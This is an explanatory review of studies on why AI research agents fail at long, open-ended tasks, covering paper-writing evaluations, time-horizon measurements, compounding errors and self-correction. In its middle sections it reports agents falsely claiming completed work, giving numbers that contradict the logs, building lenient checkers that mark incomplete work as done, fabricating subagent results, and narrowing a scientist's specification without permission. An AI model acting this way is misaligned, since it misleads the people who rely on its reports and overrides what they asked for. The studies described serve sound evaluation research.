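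Engineering was not the obstacle either. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Before the runs, nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. In an earlier project by many of the same researchers, an agent with a similar scaffold had built and released an iPhone app by itself.

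Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents tested ambitious hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the hypotheses when the results were weak. On the TabPFN question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "proof by example".

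The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims until the paper was accurate but no longer interesting, and they seldom redesigned an experiment.

The agents also had trouble backtracking. They readily reran individual experiments, but neither abandoned a whole approach and started again after the early stages. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, then spent the more than a hundred hours it had left on a paper about why the task could not be done. The setup may have encouraged this, since the agent had to submit a paper and could not just report failure. But a human researcher with that much time left would probably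 have tried another approach.

The agents also managed their resources poorly. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use what remained.

The last failure was instruction drift, in which the agents acknowledged rules early on and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

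Kokotajlo's example of noticing when one is stuck does not fully fit these logs. The agents had plenty of evidence that they were stuck, since their reviewer rejected every draft, but they did not decide to start over. The scaffold let them start a subagent with no memory of the failed approach. They hardly ever did so, though they used subagents all the time for other purposes. Better detection of failure therefore might not have saved these two projects.

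Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures. Most of them recurred. The new agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It improved on the earlier run in one respect, by finding a dataset in which the shift had occurred naturally.

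The study covers only two papers. Its graders are co-authors of the study who had answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the submissions. The study discloses as a possible bias that some members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and the agents lost some of their accumulated context each time. The scores were so low that I doubt blind graders would have accepted either paper, but two failures are too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of work. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

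### Fifteen directions from working scientists

A larger study tested some of those stronger models. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The fifteen proposals came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all needed only computation. Nine agents attempted each one, producing 135 papers.

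The agents received the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue, and a list of conditions a successful follow-up must meet. They had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped without judging its work complete, the researchers relaunched it, up to five times, and told it to assess its own work.

An AI judge then answered many specific questions about each submission. The integrity questions were about whether the paper could be trusted, for example whether its numbers matched the logs. The completeness questions were about whether the required files and records were present, and the sufficiency questions were about whether the work met the scientist's standard. A submission was valid only if it passed every question. None of the 135 did, and 114 failed on integrity.

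| Model | Integrity questions passed | Questions on the direction passed | Papers passing all integrity questions | Valid papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Six others | 54–67% | 44–71% | 0 of 15 each | 0 |

The zero in the last column makes the agents look worse than the percentages do. A paper with an 84% chance of passing each of 30 independent questions has about a one in 200 chance (0.84³⁰) of passing them all. Even at 98% per question, nearly half of all papers would fail. The number 30 is illustrative, and real errors tend to cluster, but an all-or-nothing rule can hide a lot of progress. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there is no human baseline for how often a competent scientist would pass every question.

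Some of the failures were scientific, and others were problems with documentation. The scientist had set scientific targets that 83 submissions missed, and 104 submissions contained inadequate analysis or explanation. Adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments began, were missing from 128. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the rule to 90% of the questions, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's standard on four of fifteen papers.

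Some of the integrity failures were serious. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 submissions and, in 85, numbers that contradicted the evidence. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. This suggests poor record-keeping more often than invention, though the numbers are just as misleading to readers who trust them.

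This may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the shadow evaluations, but Claude Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all fifteen of its papers in the larger study. The standards differed, since a careless mismatch between a paper and its code is enough to fail that check. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was also explicitly told to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases in which they had made up or misreported results.

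### What went wrong in the runs

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why the agents fell short. The most common problem, found in 58 of them, was lenient self-verification, or accepting a weak check as proof that the work was done. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built a completion checker from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept trusting it in later reviews.

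Other evidence suggests that false reports of completion are common. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a test of ten models on scientific workflows in the Claude Code scaffold. Of the 849 failed runs, 641 ended with a message that the work was complete.

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or carried on when it could have tried to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to develop a better way to describe an atom's surroundings for simulations of metals. Its method beat the established one in one test but did worse on the full dataset and on all three additional metals. The agent made substantial attempts to improve the method, acknowledged these results, and wrote the paper around them. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in a different field.

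In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Researchers frequently narrow projects, often sensibly, but here the agent changed a specification the scientist had given it.

The audit is better evidence that these behaviours are common than that they caused the failures. No submission succeeded, so Lee and colleagues could not check whether successful agents behave differently. An agent that verified its work strictly might have detected that it was failing and still been unable to fix the problem.

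The agents were given both the direction and the success conditions, so a lack of research taste in choosing questions cannot explain most of these failures. When a system chooses its own research question and writes a weak paper, we cannot tell whether the idea or the work was bad. Here a scientist had already supplied an idea worth pursuing, and the agents did not have to guess what an expert would want, unlike in the shadow evaluations. They still needed some judgement because about half of the directions were exploratory. An agent that has to find out where a method fails must first decide which experiment would show it.

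### How far to trust the larger study

GPT-6 Astra judged the submissions and also received the highest score. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the scientists' and found complete agreement on whether submissions met the proposed direction, but only about 69% agreement on scientific quality and impact. The scientists read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison cannot show whether Astra favours its own work.

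Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the submissions. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which gives some support to the original ranking. But it passed twice as many submissions on integrity, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the choice of judge.

The paper's figures on effort are less reliable, because they mix two versions of the data. The text refers to 105 submissions in some places and 135 in others, and one passage describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent to pass the integrity check on any paper, although the main results list three. Neither version shows a benefit from longer runs. For a given agent, the rank correlation between running time and success on the scientist's direction was about −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.14. This is weak support for Ruthenis's complaint that models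 gain little from extra time, because the comparison is between different papers and an agent may run longer on harder papers.

Lee and colleagues also divided the original papers into eight from 2024 or earlier and seven from 2026, to see whether agents could build on new work as well as on established work. Comparing the two groups would help test the narrow-training explanation, since a model has probably read far more about a method with hundreds of citations than about one that appeared in 2026. The main results pool the two groups, so they do not show whether familiarity helped.

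### Where models succeed and where they fail

The same models do much better on scientific work that someone has already completed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has 70 tasks, each a workflow that a scientist has already run in their own research, with a reference solution and automatic tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 68% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 63%. SciAgentArena's *A Living Benchmark for AI Agents in Science* found a similar division across about 200 tasks. Agents were useful in data analysis when the structure and criteria were clear, but struggled with new insights and self-directed exploration.

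In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe running an automated research system in more than ten fields. They report failures that better prompts do not easily fix, and they leave people to choose the questions and decide which results matter.

So models do well where a computer can check the result and poorly where the agent must judge its own work. Each of the explanations can account for that pattern. On the narrow-training explanation, models do better on checkable work because they have practised it most, since automatic checks supply the reward in RL. On the agency explanation, checks make up for weak self-monitoring, because the agent can see from a failed test that it has not finished. If models are inefficient learners, checks help by making it easy to generate the enormous amount of practice they need.

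Part of the contrast comes from how people count successes. On Epoch's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt per problem and failed on 66 of 68, even with an automatic check. AI looks successful in mathematics partly because a wrong proof wastes only computing time and nobody has to read it, whereas a bad research paper wastes hours or days of an expert's time. If scientists could reject bad papers as easily as Lean rejects bad proofs, agents that wrote one good paper in fifty would already be valuable.

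Optimisation fits the pattern less well. It is easy to measure whether a chess program has become stronger or a training run faster, yet METR saw no clear acceleration in either. METR suggests that people may have spent less on AI for these problems, that the problems may be harder for models, or that companies may be keeping their improvements secret. An easy automatic check does not seem to be enough to produce a clear acceleration.

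## Why do models fail as tasks get longer?

The research agents that failed worked for days and ran hundreds of experiments. Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes has many chances to ruin a task that long, so length alone may explain some of the failures.

A long task here means one that requires many decisions that depend on one another. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of about 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that researchers confuse this kind of length with how much text a model can take in at once (its context window) and with whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. A scaffold can get a long task through a small context window by summarising as it goes, while a model with an enormous window may still retain nothing between sessions.

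### The arithmetic of small errors

Suppose a task has H steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^H. Its success rate is therefore s when p^H = s, which gives a task length of H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
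| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, it can finish tasks ten times as long. Someone who watched it work before and after might conclude that it had learned to plan, when it had only become more accurate at each step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and points out that people usually read it pessimistically. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used similar assumptions in a 2023 debate to argue that current language models were doomed because their errors multiply as they write. But when p is close to 1, H at 50% success is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. As accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, the gains in accuracy shrink, but the length of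 the tasks the model can finish roughly doubles each time.

The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If it instead makes errors at a rate e per step and catches and fixes a fraction c of them, only e(1 − c) of its steps are fatal. A model that goes from fixing no errors to fixing nine in ten can then finish tasks ten times as long, just as if it had made a tenth as many errors. We therefore can't tell from a longer horizon whether a model improved at self-monitoring, which is an agency skill, or became more accurate.

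### Is the failure rate constant?

METR's time horizons are the best-known data on task length. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model's success rate against the human time. A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which its fitted success rate is 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is often much less.

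The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that the early METR results fitted the simple model fairly well, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this happens because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task.

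If he is right, agents are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon only about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Ord also noticed that people's success rate in METR's data fell more slowly as tasks got longer than it would if the risk of failure were constant. He thought people might be better than models at correcting earlier mistakes, which would fit the explanation that models lack agency skills.

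Later results fit Ord's constant-rate model less well. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes. METR attributed the gap to an unusually flat curve, since Opus 4.5 did comparatively well on the longer tasks.

A likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on the harder half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the easier half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 7 minutes, because it soon starts failing the hard tasks. But the rate doesn't reach 50% until about 49 minutes, because the agent hardly ever fails the easy ones. The 80% horizon is a seventh of the 50% horizon, even though the risk of failure per minute stays constant within each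 task.

Ord could therefore still assume that the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, and drop only the assumption that an agent has the same rate on every task. The curve would also flatten if the risk of failure fell as the work proceeded, for instance because most fatal mistakes come from misreading the instructions at the start. Success rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

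If models fail at very different rates on tasks of the same length, an obvious possible cause is that some tasks are more familiar to them, which would fit the narrow-training explanation. But the tasks might also differ in difficulty or in how clear their instructions are.

The comparison is weak evidence because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR models the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting the chance to 80% gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, which is about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and would be about 1.2 if the ratio were a third. The 27-minute figure was inferred from the curve, not from observing the model pass exactly 80% of tasks of that length. Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve by mixing short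 tasks with long ones. The 50% horizon was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

### What the horizons measure now

METR revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which put the 50% time horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It later measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

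These figures make it hard to claim that models lack any ability to do long tasks. By the simple formula, a doubling every 89 days means the rate of fatal errors halved every 89 days. But Chen and colleagues treat the trend as a reported measurement, not a law, because it is debatable whether the results carry over to messier work outside the benchmark.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the environment changes during the work, whether the agent must seek out information, and whether the situation is novel. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But their success rates improved at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, so progress on messy work did not seem to have plateaued.

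Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore consistent with the paper rejections in the shadow evaluations. The agency and narrow-training explanations both predict that models will struggle with messy tasks, the first because these tasks require more replanning and the second because they are harder to turn into RL environments.

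A model's measured time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. When METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own software, they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. An agent with a horizon of several hours may therefore be doing work that an experienced employee finishes in a fraction of that time, because the employee already knows the software. Patel thinks models lack this advantage, which comes from learning on the job.

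### Puzzles that only get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, makes one of the best-known cases against reasoning models. It uses four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves.

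Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both failed completely beyond a certain size. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

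Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude and later described as partly a joke. He argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles tested how much text a model could output. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, and some models wrote that they were stopping to save space. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models could write one. He also found that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles the models had failed had no solution.

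Limits on output can't explain all of the results, because the models were already failing often with about eight disks, which take only 255 moves. But those failures don't necessarily come from poor reasoning. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a low, constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse on a graph of puzzles solved against number of disks.

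The river-crossing result is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in the river crossing. It failed even on a solvable river crossing that needed only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the model's training data. If they are right, the error rate per step depends on familiarity, which fits the narrow-training explanation. But a river crossing also requires more search than the Tower of Hanoi, so comparing the two puzzles doesn't establish that familiarity caused the difference.

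### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues thought the models in the Apple study knew the right plan, since they followed it for many steps, but failed to carry it through. To test execution alone, they built a game that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

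All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, which had to answer directly without a chain of thought, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would have been about 50% after 69 turns. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns when they did only one of these tasks. The errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

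Larger models kept going for more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones already had all the knowledge they needed. Poor planning can't explain these failures, because the prompt included the plan. This weakens the claim that missing agency skills explain failures on long tasks in general, at least where the missing skill is planning.

More surprisingly, the error rate rose during the game. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically count against later turns. They considered two possible causes for the rise, the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's past answers with correct ones, or with a chosen proportion of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy on turn 100.

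Both causes reduced accuracy. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, though this drop almost disappeared in the largest ones. Models also did worse the more wrong answers the history contained, and greater size did not help with this. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because pretraining teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which for a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

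People usually get better at a repetitive job as they go on, but these models got worse. Both this difference and its suggested origin in pretraining fit the learning-method explanation.

But training also seems to have fixed the problem. Qwen3 models trained with RL to think before answering kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. One possible reason is that RL trains a model to succeed at the task more than to produce a likely continuation. Another is that the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the record, so each turn began afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to recheck earlier work did not reliably help. Showing them only the most recent turns did help, but this works only in tasks where the last total is all that matters.

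The thinking models had presumably never practised this game. If RL on other problems stopped them from copying their own mistakes, it taught a habit that transferred, as the agency explanation predicts. The habit didn't have to transfer far, though, since the game is simple arithmetic, which is common in RL.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered without reasoning managed only a handful. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate is constant, these limits correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then be enough to make GPT-5's limit 18 times Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

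The game is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world. They looked for the same pattern in labelled failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In these cases, the agent had typically repeated a mistake until it dominated the run. The researchers could not control the agents' histories, so the estimate depends on their reading of the records.

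### Joining short tasks into long ones

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, tested agents that had to plan for themselves. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make the task count as longer. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together.

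In all four domains, success held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply as tasks got longer. Web agents broke down when tasks were made only slightly longer, while agents working with operating systems and databases coped with larger increases. Exact success rates at each length are available for the robot arms.

| Length of robot task | GPT-5 variants | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
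| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

These success rates fall much faster than they would if errors were independent. An agent that completes 93% of short tasks should then complete about 86% of pairs of such tasks, and its rate should fall to 41% only when about twelve are joined. Longer tasks must therefore contain difficulties that the short ones don't. In one example, the agent picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second with the same gripper without putting the first down, a mistake it couldn't make in a task with only one cube.

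The agent in the robot tests also had to write its whole plan in advance. The software then carried out the plan, and a person judged the result. Because the agent could not see a dropped cube and adjust, the steep fall in performance is evidence about its planning, not its ability to notice errors.

Wang and colleagues had a language model sort 1,995 failed runs into seven categories. Planning errors were the largest category for both model families, accounting for 65% of the GPT failures and 47% of the Claude failures. Memory limitation was second for GPT, at 18%. The second largest category for Claude, at 33%, was trouble with the environment, such as not noticing that a command had failed. Misunderstood instructions were third for Claude, at 17%.

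This result supports the agency explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the planning category is very broad. It includes choosing a wrong command or writing code with a syntax error, even when the agent's overall plan was sound. The differences between domains also give some support to the narrow-training explanation, because a general weakness in planning wouldn't by itself make web agents fail so much earlier than database agents.

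The category for early mistakes that build up through later steps accounted for only 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' estimate that a fifth to a half of failures on other benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. The two groups may have labelled similar runs differently, since an agent that keeps repeating a bad action could be classed as planning badly or as self-conditioning. The low figure doesn't refute the simple formula, which needs only one fatal mistake, not a chain of connected ones.

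The judge agreed well with a human expert on 40 runs, but two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The paper's main text lists the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but a caption to the failure results lists the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grouped totals in the main text also don't match those in the appendix. The exact mix of causes is therefore less certain than the sharp drop in performance as tasks get longer.

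Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, partly because the gap between the two models narrowed as tasks grew longer. But any two models will score about the same once both fail nearly every task. Sinha and colleagues varied model size while holding everything else constant, which Wang and colleagues did not, and found that size helped a good deal in their simpler setting.

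### Getting stuck on an early idea

Novel work usually requires finding out how something behaves, but these tests don't. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places agents in three small worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent moves around a grid and must work out how five letters affect its score and energy. In another, it enters strings of letters and must infer the five rules that transform them. In the third, it breeds alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene and must work out how they inherit their traits. The agents have a notebook and can run code. Because the rules are invented, an agent can't recall the answers from its training data.

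The best model averaged about 14 points, and the 33 human participants averaged about 27. People also found these worlds hard, so both scores are low.

From the records, Luo and colleagues identified a failure they call in-context locking, in which an agent commits to an early assumption or routine and doesn't revise it. In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue organisms with white ones, got similar offspring, and wrote nearly identical notes for dozens of steps. Each note ended with the right next step, a plan to investigate the deaths among the offspring, but the model then crossed blue with white again.

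This is close to the agency skill that Kokotajlo described as noticing when one is stuck, and it occurred in a world where nobody had practised. The statistical evidence for locking is weaker than the examples. Luo and colleagues found that GLM-4.5's word choice became more predictable as a run went on. Locking would cause this, but so would learning something or settling into a standard format for its notes.

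They also claim that length, more than the difficulty of the individual rules, is the main obstacle. In the grid world, they varied the number of hidden rules from one to five and let GLM-4.5 explore without limit. Its score fell from 34.4% of the available points with one rule to 14.1% with two and 5.6% with five. However, the available points rise with the number of rules. Multiplying each score by the number of rules shows that the model identified about 0.34 of a rule per run with one rule and about 0.28 with two to five. Nearly all of the decline therefore comes from dividing a similar number of identified rules by a larger total. With more rules to find, the model was not much worse at finding a first one, but it failed to go on and find others, even with unlimited attempts.

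Extra steps did little to help GLM-4.5. Its score in the grid world peaked at 125 steps and was lower at 150, and in the genetics laboratory it did best with the smallest allowance of 25 steps. Some agents gave up early when they were allowed to decide when to stop. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from about 71 tool calls in the genetics laboratory to 12. These results match Ruthenis's complaint that models gain little from extra hours.

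GLM-4.5 benefited more from extra steps when its conversation was cleared after growing too long and it continued from its own notes. As in Sinha and colleagues' game, the model did better when it saw less of its own history. This counts against the idea that it entirely lacked the necessary ability.

UltraHorizon tested five models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher. But the 2026 shadow evaluations showed that newer models still settle too early.

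## Why do models miss their own mistakes, and can a scaffold make up for it?

Models may stick with a bad approach partly because they have seen few examples of anyone abandoning one. Published text mostly records finished work, so a model trained to predict it gets little practice at noticing its own mistakes.

### Why copying does not teach recovery

Robotics researchers met this problem long before language models. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings hardly ever show what to do at the edge. When the program drifts there, as it will sooner or later, it has few examples to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

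Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how badly early mistakes can compound when a program imitates an expert. Suppose the program departs from the expert with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert visits, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the loss. In a task of T steps, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most about ε, and in the worst case all the remaining T − t steps then go wrong. Adding up ε(T − t) over every t gives about εT²/2. Their general bound on the extra loss is εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra loss.

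*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example where the number of mistakes does grow this way. During training, the model always sees the correct previous output. If it errs once in 1,000 steps under that condition, we would expect 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. But by the paper's formula, a model that has to build on its own outputs can make about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps.

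Their remedy is to train the program on situations it brings about itself. The program first learns to copy the recordings and then drives. An expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, the program retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. If the program still errs with probability ε in these situations, the extra penalty over a task of T steps is at most uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a task of 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001 and u = 3, this bound is 3, while the bound for plain copying is 1,000. The improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

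RL on a model's own attempts resembles this second kind of training because the attempts include wrong turns, and training reinforces the attempts that reach a good result despite them. But no expert supplies the right next step, so the model can only learn recoveries it already makes occasionally, and only from the kinds of mistakes its training tasks provoke.

The εT² bound may be too pessimistic about pretraining. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) responds to it by showing that the choice of loss matters. A learner that minimises −log p, as language models do in pretraining, can match the expert's whole runs to within a distance that depends on the number of recorded runs and the number of policies it chooses among, but not on the run length T. However, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) points out that this guarantee assumes the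 learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If it can't, efficient algorithms can only partly stop errors from growing. Language models probably can't, because much of what human authors know and think never reaches the page. Even a perfect copy of finished text would make mistakes rarer without showing the model how to repair them.

If imitation is a poor way to learn to recover from mistakes, models trained with RL on their own attempts should correct themselves better than models trained only by imitation.

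### Which mistakes can models correct?

In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and answer again. After two rounds of review, every model was less accurate than it had been at first.

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | If review stops once the answer is right |
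|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies had reported gains. Their researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were left alone and even random changes to wrong ones would raise the score. Without the correct answers as a guide, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its mathematics answers, and when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. The size of the loss also depended on how the review request was worded. After a single review, Llama 2's mathematics score fell from 62% to 43.5% with one wording, but only to 58% with another.

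Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. But a model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't check its work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, the failure clearly isn't due to missing arithmetic knowledge.

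Tsui measures the gap with a "blind spot" score, which is 1 minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 40% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. Fourteen open models without reasoning training, tested on problems from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics, had an average blind spot of 64.5%.

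Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on.

The word "Wait" contains no mathematics and does not indicate where the error is, so it could hardly give a model the ability to find and repair the mistake. The model must already have had that ability without using it, probably because of its training data. In the ordinary collections of example answers that Tsui examined, the median answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large collections generated by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand answers that included corrections removed most of its blind spot. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot before any such fine-tuning, as would be expected if models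 imitate the answers they are trained on.

Models seem to miss their own mistakes partly because the mistakes appear in their own turn rather than the user's. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the user's message and when it was in their own reply, and found a consistent difference. Shifting a model's activity towards the pattern for a user's message made it correct more of its own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it must work some other way.

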